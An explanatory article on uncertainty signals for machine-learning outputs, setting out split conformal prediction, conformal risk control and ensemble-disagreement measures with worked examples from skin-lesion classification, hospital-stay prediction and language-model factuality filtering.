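# Conformal Prediction and Ensemble Disagreement as Uncertainty Signals for Those Who Act on a Model's Output

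## What an uncertainty signal is and who receives it

An uncertainty signal is information about how likely a machine-learning model's answer is to be wrong, sent with that answer. The signal's consumer is the person or program that acts on the answer. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, group the methods for producing such signals into four families, including conformal prediction and model ensembling. Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of candidates that contains the correct answer at a chosen average rate. Model ensembling gives the same input to several models and measures how far their answers differ.

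Suppose a general practitioner sees a patient whose mole has changed colour. The doctor photographs the mole and submits the picture to a skin-image classifier, a model that assigns each image a diagnosis from a fixed list. The classifier returns one word, "benign", and the doctor must decide whether to refer the patient to a dermatologist or send them home.

*Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods* (Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) reports that five-year survival for melanoma is above 99% while the tumour is still local, and about a third once it has spread. Benign and malignant lesions can look nearly identical even under a dermatoscope, the magnifying instrument that skin specialists use. The reference test is to examine the tissue under a microscope, which means cutting some of it out, so doctors reserve it for lesions they already suspect. Missing a melanoma can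 be fatal, whereas a needless referral takes up a specialist's time and may leave a scar.

Even if the classifier was right on 95 of the last 100 pictures, the doctor still does not know whether it is right about this patient. As Koole and colleagues point out, aggregate accuracy does not show which individual predictions to trust. It can also make a useless tool look good. Roughly 70% of the images in their collection are benign, so a program that labeled every picture "benign" would be right about 70% of the time and miss every cancer.

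Language models sometimes guess when they do not know the answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often this happens with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and for GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon.

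The rate leaves out the questions that a model got right, so 59% does not mean that most of Astra's answers were wrong. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the remaining 42%, or about one question in twenty overall. Carbon's accuracy was ten percentage points higher than Argon's, but it gave wrong answers to a larger share of the questions it did not get right. A ranking by accuracy therefore does not show how far to trust a given reply.

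### People and programs as consumers

The doctor is an operator, a human consumer who must decide or intervene. An operator can weigh a signal alongside other information, such as the patient's history and the other moles on the same back, and can ask a colleague. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study of people who look for melanoma, describes highly experienced clinicians who turned to AI for a second opinion in the few cases where they were unsure. Some likened the tool to a colleague with more expertise, others to a peer or to someone less expert than themselves. A signal that varied from case to case could help here, since the same classifier may deserve deference on one mole and none on the next. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a review of the field, calls for tools that return a diagnosis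 with a confidence level and an estimate of uncertainty, and that suggest a referral when the case is uncertain or the risk is high.

A program can respond to uncertainty only in ways that someone has specified in advance. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, list the possible responses: abstain, pass the case to another model, defer to a human expert, or inform the user. Programs usually choose a response by using a threshold τ. If v(x), a number that expresses confidence in the model's answer for input x, is greater than τ, the program releases the answer. Otherwise it abstains or refers the case. *Uncertainty-Aware and Explainable Ensemble Deep Learning Framework for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) uses two thresholds. The top label's probability must reach one, and the entropy, which grows as the probability spreads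 over more labels, must stay below the other. An image that fails either test can go to a dermatologist.

Developers commonly choose τ in one of two ways. The first is to meet a referral quota. If a clinic's dermatologists can see one case in five, the developer takes labelled cases that were not used in training, finds the confidence value below which 20% of them fall, and sets τ there. The program then answers about 80% of cases itself, provided that new patients resemble the old ones. The second is to weigh the harm of a wrong answer against the harm of a referral. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a referral as a loss of a, the expected loss from answering equals the probability of error, so the program should refer whenever that probability exceeds a. If a wrong answer does twenty times the harm of a referral, a is 1/20, and the program refers every case with more than a 5%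 chance of error.

The quota rule works with any signal that ranks the doubtful cases correctly, whatever its units, but the price rule requires a true probability.

Actual clinics use a mix of people and programs. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* follows 1,230 suspected skin cancers through the first three months of AI use at one trust of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). For 711 of them, the AI suggested a diagnosis and the patient next saw a dermatologist in person. For the other 519, an independent dermatologist reviewed the AI's assessment and then either discharged the patient or arranged a visit, so a specialist was involved in every case. Dermatologists interviewed for *User and Developer Views on Using AI Technologies* suggested going further and having AI keep obviously benign lesions out of dermatology clinics. Stanciuc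 (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, reports that DERM, a classifier from the company Skin Analytics, has since gone live across 18 NHS trusts. It discharges patients with lesions it judges harmless without a dermatologist's review, so no specialist is there to catch a confident mistake.

### Kinds of uncertainty

An answer can be uncertain for different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness that the available inputs cannot resolve. For example, two moles may look the same in a photograph although only one is a melanoma, and training on more photographs will not help the model tell them apart. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data or a better model could reduce it. A classifier trained mostly on images of light skin, for instance, has learned little about how moles look on dark skin.

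The distinction matters because the remedies differ. For the look-alike moles, the doctor needs a new kind of evidence about this patient, such as a biopsy. For the unfamiliar skin type, a different reader may be enough, and the developer should collect more pictures. Ruggieri and Pugnana draw a similar distinction. A program may abstain from answering because the case lies close to the boundary between two diagnoses, or because it lies far from anything in the training data, as when a hospital uses a model on patients younger than any in that data.

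A model's probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the predicted events occur. In Rudner and Toner's example, a model reads eye scans, and of the scans to which it assigns an 80% chance of disease, eight in ten should show disease. Calibrated probabilities are useful even when they don't change the most likely diagnosis. Scans with a 0.1% and a 30% chance of disease are both "probably healthy", but a doctor would handle the two patients differently.

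Most classifiers already give each label a score, and because the scores add up to one, they look like probabilities. Rudner and Toner give two reasons to distrust them. First, training rewards accurate labels more than accurate percentages, so a label scored at 99.9% is not necessarily more likely to be right than one scored at 95%. Second, the classifier must divide 100% among the labels it has. If a squashed insect covers the postcode on an envelope, a digit reader will still spread its scores over the digits 0 to 9, because it has no option for "none of these".

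A good signal must also distinguish between cases, which calibration does not guarantee. In a population where 30% of lesions are malignant, a program that returned "30%" for every patient would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone tell malignant lesions from benign ones.

All of these properties depend on the data used to measure them. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model is used on and the cases it was trained or calibrated on. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car trained on the roads of San Francisco and then used in a snowy Boston winter. Engineers can prepare for such a change if they expect it. Unforeseen shifts are harder to handle, and a model that was well calibrated in the laboratory is not guaranteed to stay well calibrated when they occur.

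### How to score a warning

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a signal ranks a random failure above a random success. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a classifier got two pictures wrong, with uncertainty values of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right, with values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The failure has the higher value in five of the six possible pairs of one failure and one success, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

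An alarm needs a threshold as well as a ranking. Its balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures it flags and the share of successes it leaves unflagged. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong. An alarm that never sounds is right about 95% of the answers, but its balanced accuracy is only 0.5 because it catches none of the failures. An alarm that catches 40 of the 50 errors and stays silent on 760 of the 950 correct answers scores 0.8, but 190 of its 230 alarms are false. An operator who has to investigate every alarm may find this impractical despite the respectable score.

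Lead time is the time between a warning and the failure that follows. If an alarm sounds nine seconds into a robot's task and the robot drops a cup at twelve seconds, the lead time is three seconds. Lead time matters for systems that act step by step, because an operator may still be able to intervene. The mole classifier gives a single answer, so its warning can only come with that answer.

### Four positions on what to send

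Researchers disagree about which signal the consumer should get. Some would send a prediction set with guaranteed coverage, coverage being the share of cases in which the set contains the truth. The doctor might receive "harmless mole or melanoma" from a method whose sets include the right diagnosis 90% of the time, after its developers had fixed the cut-off on labelled cases kept apart for the purpose. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (2025) applies the method to skin lesions and treats the length of the list as a sign of how hard the picture is. Fayyad, Alijani and Najjaran (2023), in *Empirical Validation of Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Skin Lesions Classification*, call conformal prediction the preferred choice for decisions in safety-critical applications. (Writers on abstaining models, Ruggieri and Pugnana among them,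 also use "coverage" for the share of cases that a model answers at all, which is a different quantity.)

Others would show the doctor how much several models disagree. Separately trained models tend to agree on inputs like their training data and may diverge on unfamiliar ones, so a wide spread of answers is a sign to the doctor that this mole is unlike those in the training data. Rudner and Toner say the approach is popular because it often gives good estimates in practice, though training several models takes more computation than training one.

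A third group wants a calibrated probability. "A 4% chance of melanoma" lets the doctor, or a program that assigns a numerical penalty to each mistake, weigh the harm of a missed cancer against the burden of a referral.

The remaining position is to rely more on outside evidence than on the model's self-assessment. That evidence might be an observed outcome, such as a biopsy result, or the output of a monitor, a separate program that tracks the model's behaviour. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) partly support this position by advising clinics against confidence thresholds based on a general-purpose model's rating of its own diagnosis.

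These positions can be combined, and a clinic could show a probability and also audit it against biopsies. They part on four questions.

A coverage of 90% is an average over many patients, so it does not guarantee 90% coverage for the particular patient a doctor is treating. The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. Rudner and Toner object that this assumption often fails, that the failure is often impossible to detect, and that it happens in the applications where people most want a warning.

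Agreement among models does not guarantee that they are correct, because several models can make the same mistake on the same picture. Their low disagreement then reassures the doctor when a warning is needed.

A consumer can often see trouble in what a system does, as when a robot's arm starts to drift off course. An uncertainty signal is therefore worth computing only if it helps the consumer detect trouble sooner, or detect failures that the outputs do not reveal.

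Rudner and Toner expect that whether uncertainty signals improve people's decisions will depend heavily on interface design and on how well users understand when an estimate may be unreliable. A doctor can receive an accurate signal and still refer the same patients as before.

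## The case for prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction grew out of a method for factory quality control. Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who originated statistical quality control, wanted limits that would contain a specified share of a factory's output. In 1941, according to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Wilks, Samuel Stanley* (2008), the statistician Samuel Wilks showed how to set these "tolerance limits" using the sorted measurements. The limits hold for any continuous distribution, so an engineer doesn't have to assume that the output follows a bell curve.

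Suppose an engineer tests 99 fuses and sorts the currents at which they melt. The 99 values divide the number line into 100 gaps, including the open-ended ones below the lowest value and above the highest. The melting current of the next fuse from the same production line is equally likely to fall in any of these gaps. The range from the 5th smallest value to the 95th spans 90 of them, so it has a 90% chance of containing the next fuse's value.

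Wilks's limits are the same for every fuse. Conformal prediction applies the same counting to a model's errors, which lets the limits change with the input. Before conformal prediction, Abraham Wald extended Wilks's limits to several measurements at once in 1943, and John Tukey extended them to regions of any shape in 1947, as Hulsman (2022) describes in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their colleagues developed conformal prediction in the 1990s, and Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out its theory in a 2005 book, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012), Vovk interprets split conformal prediction, the form most developers now use, as a "conditional" version of Wilks's limits.

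### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The developer starts with a trained model and chooses α, the share of cases in which the prediction set may miss the truth. For 90% coverage, α is 0.1. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the procedure, which amounts to four steps.

1. Hold back n labelled cases that played no part in training. These are the calibration set.
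2. Give the true label of each calibration case a nonconformity score, a number saying how badly a candidate answer fits the model's prediction for that input. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the label.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one with rank k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as the threshold. The brackets mean "round up".
4. For a new case, score every possible label and put into the prediction set each label that scores no higher than the threshold.

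Take a skin-image classifier with three diagnoses and a calibration set of 99 pictures. With α = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90. Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.82. A label then enters the set if 1 minus its probability is at most 0.82, which means that its probability must be at least 0.18. Two new patients send in pictures:

| Diagnosis | Picture A: probability | Picture A: score | Picture B: probability | Picture B: score |
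|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless mole | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Melanoma | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

For picture A, only "harmless mole" scores below 0.82, so the set has one label. For picture B, all three labels score below it, so the doctor receives the full list.

A threshold of 0.82 reflects a weak classifier, one that gave the true diagnosis a probability below 18% in nine of the 99 calibration cases. With a better classifier, the 90th score might be 0.60, so a label would need a probability of at least 40% to be included. Picture B's set would then shrink to "harmless mole" alone, while coverage would stay at 90%.

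The calibration set can be too small for the chosen error rate. With eight cases and α = 0.1, the threshold would be the ninth smallest of eight scores. No such score exists, so the procedure sets the threshold to infinity and returns every label. A finite threshold requires at least nine calibration cases for 90% coverage and 99 for 99% coverage.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof makes one assumption about the data, which is that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. This means that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, although they are not independent, because each card dealt changes what remains. Pictures from one clinic in random order would be exchangeable, but not if the calibration pictures all came from an old camera and the new patient's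 picture came from its replacement.

Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the scores of the true labels in the calibration set, and let Sₙ₊₁ be the score of the new patient's true label. Nobody can compute Sₙ₊₁ until the diagnosis is known, but the proof requires only that it exists. The developer fixed the model and the scoring rule before looking at the calibration cases, so the same rule produces all n+1 scores. If all n+1 cases are exchangeable, their scores are too. Ignoring ties, Sₙ₊₁ is therefore equally likely to have any rank among the n+1 scores, so each rank has probability 1/(n+1).

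The prediction set contains the true label exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is no higher than the threshold, which is the k-th smallest calibration score. This happens exactly when fewer than k calibration scores lie below Sₙ₊₁, or in other words when Sₙ₊₁ ranks k-th or lower among all n+1 scores. Hence

P(the set contains the truth) = k/(n+1) = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1) ≥ 1−α.

In the example this is 90/100, or 90%. Rounding up adds less than 1/(n+1) to the coverage, so the sets are not needlessly cautious. Ties between scores can only raise it.

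The formula uses n+1 because the new case is ranked along with the n calibration cases. With 20 calibration cases and a 90% target, a developer who took the 18th smallest score would get coverage of only 18/21, or about 86%. The formula gives the 19th smallest score, for coverage of 19/21, or just over 90%.

For the proof to hold, the calibration cases must also stay out of training. A model usually fits its training cases better than new ones, so including the calibration cases would make their scores, and therefore the threshold, too low. Full conformal prediction, the original version of the method, avoids holding data back. It adds the new case to the training data with each candidate label in turn and refits the model each time. For a large neural network, that would mean several training runs per patient, whereas split conformal prediction needs only one in total.

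The result is marginal coverage, an average over all the patients and calibration sets that could have been drawn. A later section discusses what this leaves unresolved for an individual patient. A clinic also calibrates only once, and its calibration set may give coverage below the target. Hulsman shows that, without ties, the coverage obtained from one fixed calibration set follows a beta distribution, as it did for Wilks's limits. With 99 cases and a 90% target, the standard deviation is about three percentage points, so true coverage of 87% or 93% would not be unusual. With 999 cases, it is about one point. A developer who wants to be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage can use the 95th smallest score from the same 99 cases instead of the 90th.

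### The size of the set as a signal

A consumer can judge uncertainty by how many labels a prediction set contains. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual interpretation: one label means confidence, several labels mean uncertainty, and an empty set means the case is too unusual for any label to fit. Empty sets cannot occur in the three-diagnosis example, because the top label always has a probability of at least one third, but they can occur with more labels or a lower threshold.

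The labels in a prediction set are also informative. In *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, Bellotti and Zhao (2025) describe a patient who may have one of four diseases, A to D. If the set is {B, D}, the doctor can choose tests that distinguish B from D. Bellotti and Zhao also say that, at the 95% level, the patient has B or D with 95% probability. This overstates the guarantee, which is an average over cases. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn against applying that average to a single set.

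Higher coverage makes the lists longer. If the clinic moved from 90% to 95%, it would use the 95th smallest score, perhaps 0.88. The cut-off would drop to a probability of 12%, and melanoma would join the list for picture A. At 100% coverage, every list would contain every label.

Set size appears to follow difficulty in practice. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested many language models on multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams and from a private collection of clinical cases. They calibrated on 30% of the questions, aimed for 90% coverage on the rest, and found that larger sets went with lower accuracy. They conclude that a program can use set size to determine when to abstain.

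The results were less encouraging in another test, where the researchers had a language model find and delete the details needed to answer each question. Those deletions should increase uncertainty, but the sets grew only a little, much less than when the researchers left the question whole and added an option to abstain. Part of that gap may be mechanical, since an extra option is one more label that a set can contain. Still, a doctor would want the list of possible answers to grow more than that when a crucial symptom is missing from the notes.

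How well set size follows difficulty also depends on the score. The simple score applies the same probability cut-off to every case. Suppose a classifier gives eight diagnoses for one picture the probabilities 0.17, 0.16, 0.15, 0.14, 0.13, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.05. With a cut-off of 0.18 the set would be empty, even though nearly all the diagnoses remain plausible according to the model's output. A cumulative-probability score deals with this by adding up the probabilities from the most likely label down to the candidate, which gives scores of 0.17, 0.33, 0.48, 0.62, 0.75, 0.87, 0.95 and 1. The developer has to calibrate a new threshold for these scores, and if it were 0.85 the set would hold five diagnoses. Under the same threshold picture A would keep one label, and picture B, with scores of 0.45, 0.80 and 1, would keep two.

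The simple score, 1 minus a label's probability, would give the smallest sets on average if the model's probabilities were exactly right. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) proves that the smallest sets on average come from scoring each label by 1 divided by its true probability given the input, and 1 minus that probability puts labels in the same order. A developer who chooses cumulative scores gets somewhat larger sets on average, but their size follows the difficulty of the case.

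### Intervals for numerical predictions

When the answer is a number, the prediction set is usually an interval. Suppose a model predicts how many days a patient will stay in hospital. The simplest nonconformity score is the absolute error, the distance between the predicted and the actual stay. If the threshold is 2.5 days and the prediction is 6, the interval runs from 3.5 to 8.5 days.

This method gives every patient an interval of the same width, even if some stays are far harder to predict than others. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe two remedies. One divides each error by an estimate of the typical error for that kind of patient, which could come from the spread of an ensemble. With a threshold of 1.5, the interval extends 1.5 days either side of the prediction for a patient whose typical error is one day, and six days either side for a patient whose typical error is four days.

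The other remedy, conformalized quantile regression, starts from a model that predicts a range, with an estimated 5% of outcomes below it and 5% above. The score is the distance from the true value to the nearer end of the range, positive if the value falls outside and negative if it falls inside. Calibration uses these scores to set a threshold, which is subtracted from the lower end of the range and added to the upper end. A threshold of 0.7 would widen a range of 4 to 9 days to 3.3 to 9.7, while a threshold of −0.4 would narrow it to 4.4 to 8.6. The interval can be lopsided, which suits hospital stays, where a few patients remain for months.

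### Answers from language models

Machcha and colleagues could use the standard method because a multiple-choice question gives a language model a fixed list of labels, which free text does not. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) treats each possible next token, a word or word fragment, as a label. The vocabulary is so large that sets with the required coverage can become too long to be informative, so the paper proposes shortening them by first ruling out part of the vocabulary. Even with a short list of next tokens, a consumer would not know whether the finished answer is true.

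Other researchers build the set from whole answers. The program asks the model the same question several times, and a verifier scores each answer, with lower scores for better answers. In *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026), a calibration question's score is the lowest score among its correct answers. If the model produced a wrong answer scored 0.2 and correct answers scored 0.3 and 0.6, the question's score is 0.3. In the simplest version, the developer uses the calibration score of rank k as the threshold and returns every sampled answer that scores at or below it. The set then contains at least one correct answer at the chosen rate.

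This fails if none of the samples is correct. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) points out that such a calibration question has no ordinary score, because there is no correct answer to measure. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026), which groups sampled answers by meaning, derives the resulting limit on coverage. If the model fails to produce a correct answer for 15% of questions, no threshold can raise coverage above 85%. The developer can draw more samples or restrict the guarantee to questions with a correct sampled answer, but a consumer cannot tell which questions those are.

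Long answers need a different approach because a biography or medical summary may contain thirty claims, most of them true. In 2024, Mohri and Hashimoto proposed removing doubtful claims until the rest of the answer meets an error limit. A program splits the answer into separate claims, gives each a confidence value, deletes those below a threshold and joins the rest. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) gives the formula behind the threshold, in which a calibration answer's score is the smallest threshold at which every remaining claim is true.

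Say an answer contains five claims, with confidence values of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, and the claims at 0.70 and 0.30 are false. The remaining claims are all true only if the threshold removes the claim at 0.70, so the answer's score is 0.70. The developer scores 99 answers this way and takes the 90th smallest score, which might be 0.80. From then on, the program keeps only claims with confidence above 0.80, and in at least 90% of answers everything it keeps will be true. The drawback is that it also removes some true claims, such as the one at 0.60.

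How much text remains after filtering depends on how good the confidence scores are and how many false claims the model wrote. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) suggests keeping more by using a stronger model, better scores or retrieved documents. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) uses several models to filter the claims and can set a separate threshold for each group of questions. Deleting one step in a chain of reasoning can leave the next without support, so *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as true.

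The guarantee is only as good as the labels in the calibration set. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) studies answers based on retrieved documents and uses a small language model, gpt-5-nano, both to split the answers into claims and to label each claim as factual or not. When those labels are wrong, a 90% guarantee means 90% agreement with the labels rather than with the facts. The guarantee is also satisfied when the program deletes every claim from an answer, in effect abstaining, because an empty answer contains nothing false.

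### Conformal risk control

Coverage counts every miss equally. Conformal risk control extends the guarantee to any loss that has an upper limit and never increases as the sets grow, such as the share of a patient's malignant lesions that a scanner fails to flag. Hulsman defines the guarantee as an expected loss of at most α, and shows that the method gives the same sets as split conformal prediction when the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise.

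To calibrate, the developer adds up the losses on the n calibration cases, adds the largest possible loss once to stand for the new case, and divides by n+1. The developer then chooses the threshold that gives the smallest sets while keeping the result at or below α. With 99 cases, α = 0.1 and a loss of 1 per miss, the sets may miss at most nine cases, because (9+1)/100 = 0.1. The threshold is therefore the 90th smallest score, as before.

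A developer can use the same calculation to decide when a program should abstain. Let the loss be 1 if the program releases a wrong answer and 0 if it releases a right one or abstains. Raising the confidence threshold never increases this loss. With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.05, the developer picks the lowest threshold at which the program releases no more than four wrong answers, since (4+1)/100 = 0.05. On average, at most 5% of new questions will then receive a wrong answer. That 5% is a share of all questions, including those on which the program abstains, so if it answers only half of them, up to 10% of its answers may be wrong.

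### The advocates' case

Advocates of conformal prediction stress that it can be applied to any model, including a supplier's product whose workings the clinic cannot inspect, because it uses only the model's outputs. Angelopoulos and colleagues emphasise that coverage holds even if the model fits the data very badly. A classifier that guessed at random would still yield 90% coverage, though its lists would be long.

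The guarantee holds for data from any distribution, unlike textbook prediction intervals for linear regression, which need errors that follow a bell curve with constant spread. It also holds for the number of cases the clinic has, such as 99, whereas many statistical guarantees hold only as the sample grows without limit.

Methods without such a guarantee can miss their intended coverage badly. Bellotti and Zhao compare conformal intervals with those from QD-Soft, another method for producing prediction intervals. When estimating the age of children's bones from X-rays, the conformal intervals contained the true value about as often as intended, while the QD-Soft intervals contained it far too often in some cases and far too rarely in others. On a second dataset, both methods' intervals contained the true value slightly less often than intended, but the conformal intervals came closer to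 the target.

Advocates can also argue that anyone who wants this guarantee has to use conformal prediction. Tibshirani and colleagues give a new proof of the known result that any method whose sets reach the chosen coverage for all exchangeable data must be a form of conformal prediction. Any other method has to assume more about the data or guarantee less.

A calibrated probability would tell the doctor more than a list, and Hullman and colleagues accept that it translates more directly into a decision. But they note that making probabilities reliable across many overlapping groups at once takes more data than most projects with many labels have. Prediction sets are also the best signal for a decision maker who wants to limit the worst outcome, by a theorem that a later section examines.

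Finally, the user chooses the error rate. A clinic that fears missed melanomas can ask for 99% coverage and accept longer lists. If the clinic later gets a worse classifier and recalibrates, coverage stays at 99% but the lists grow, so the doctors can see that the new classifier is less useful.

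## The case for disagreement among several models

Disagreement among models can be measured without labelled cases, which a prediction set needs to fix its threshold. A clinic with no confirmed diagnoses can run five classifiers on a new image and see whether they return the same answer. The result is also specific to that image, whereas a coverage rate of 90% describes many images together. Disagreement comes with no guarantee, however, so the case for it rests on an explanation of why models should diverge where they are likely to be wrong, and on tests of whether they do.

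### Why members agree on familiar cases

Training adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the output fits the training cases. Because the weights start at random values, two networks with the same design and training data end up with different weights. Both fit the training cases, so they give similar answers where those cases are plentiful, but little constrains their answers elsewhere. Google PAIR's interactive explainer *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles* describes how separately trained networks tend to give different answers, each overconfident, on inputs unlike the training data.

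Suppose a clinic trains five classifiers on the same pictures, nearly all of light skin. One classifier may rely on a lesion's outline and another on its contrast with the surrounding skin. Both rules give the same diagnoses on light skin, so training favours neither. On dark skin the contrast changes, and the two rules give different diagnoses.

*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared networks trained to classify small photographs. Snapshots from a single training run made much the same predictions. Networks from different random starts reached similar accuracy but disagreed on far more pictures, and their weights were essentially unrelated. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) gives the usual interpretation, which is that a network's error, plotted against its weights, forms a landscape with many low basins, and separate training runs reliably end in different ones.

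Models trained from different starting points can still make the same errors, which a later section examines. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes an ensemble that was trained only on handwritten digits and then shown letters. Its members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1.

### Measuring disagreement

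The simplest measure of disagreement is the vote split. If four of five classifiers label a lesion "harmless mole" and one labels it "melanoma", a fifth of the votes go against the majority. But the split doesn't include the classifiers' probabilities, so a vote at 51% counts as much as one at 99%.

The spread of the probabilities keeps that information. *The best of all worlds* (Moustakidis, Moustakidis and colleagues, 2026) uses five networks to judge whether a candidate event in a gravitational-wave detector is a real signal. For each event, the researchers compute the standard deviation of the five scores and the range from lowest to highest. By default, they flag an event as uncertain if its range exceeds the average range by more than 1.96 standard deviations. If the ranges followed a bell curve, that rule would flag about one event in forty.

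A third measure separates disagreement from doubt that all the members share. It uses entropy, which for a yes-or-no question with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p).

Entropy is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0 bits when the answer is certain. To measure disagreement among M members, a program averages their probabilities, takes the entropy of that average, and subtracts the mean of the members' own entropies:

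disagreement = H(average of p₁, …, p_M) − average of H(p₁), …, H(p_M).

An ensemble can assign two pictures the same average probability of melanoma, 0.5, with different amounts of disagreement. For the first picture, every member assigns 0.5. The pooled entropy and each member's own entropy are both 1 bit, so disagreement is 0 bits. For the second picture, half the members assign 0.05 and half assign 0.95. The pooled entropy is again 1 bit, but each member's own entropy is only about 0.29 bits, which leaves about 0.71 bits of disagreement.

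A doctor who saw only the average could not tell these pictures apart. For the first, every member's prediction is uncertain, which suggests that the picture itself is ambiguous (aleatoric uncertainty) and that a different test is needed. For the second, the members make confident predictions, half of which must be wrong, which suggests epistemic uncertainty. The table includes two more pictures for which the vote is misleading.

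| Members' probabilities of melanoma | Vote | Standard deviation | Pooled entropy (bits) | Mean member entropy (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.50 | Undecided | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Half 0.05, half 0.95 | Evenly split | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Half 0.49, half 0.51 | Evenly split | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | less than 0.001 |
| Half 0.55, half 0.95 | Unanimous | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.17 |

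Statisticians call the entropy measure the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is also the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member, which is how much uncertainty about the answer would fall if one knew which member had produced it. For the second picture, knowing the member reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.29. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues summed over the members instead of averaging, so their figure is M times larger.

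A similar split works for numerical predictions. If each member predicts a value and a variance for the noise around it, the variance of the pooled prediction is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their predicted values. Suppose five members predict hospital stays of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 days, each with a variance of 4. The predicted values have a variance of 2, so the total variance is 6, a standard deviation of about 2.4 days. The spread of the predicted values alone would omit the 4 that comes from noise. In a small test on artificial data, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that the spread of five ordinary networks' predictions was a worse guide to uncertainty than the variance a single network had learned to predict.

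### Where the members come from

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed "deep ensembles" nearly a decade ago. The developer trains several networks, five by default, on the same data, each with a different random start and a different order of cases, then averages their outputs. An older approach trains each network on a random resample of the data, but a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct cases, and networks trained that way did worse.

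On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the error rate was 22.2% for one network, 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten, so most of the gain came from the first few members. The uncertainty estimates also improved. When an ensemble trained on digits was given letters, the entropy of its predictions rose as members were added. Five members take five times the computation to train and run, and five times the memory to store.

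Monte Carlo dropout gets different answers from a single network, so the developer trains and stores only one, although each answer still takes a separate run. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each step of training, and the Monte Carlo version keeps doing so after training, so every run gives a slightly different answer. In the test with letters, this method remained highly confident about some of them. Fort and colleagues later suggested that this happens because dropout samples stay close to the one solution they started from, and their predictions resemble each other much more than those of separately trained networks.

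Many models have become too large for full ensembles. By 2023, Google PAIR described these ensembles as "just too big" for modern large text and vision models, and pointed to methods that build an ensemble inside a single network.

Second, developers began to train networks to produce the right amount of spread. *Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) notes that early weather ensembles built from dropout or separately trained networks had too little spread. Cheon's ensemble combines three networks with 17 dropout runs each, for 51 members, and trains them on a score that penalises both error and a poorly chosen spread. Training takes the equivalent of 2.7 days on one data-centre graphics chip. Using one network instead of three worsened that score by only 0.8%, so dropout can supply most of the useful variety when the network is trained to produce the right spread.

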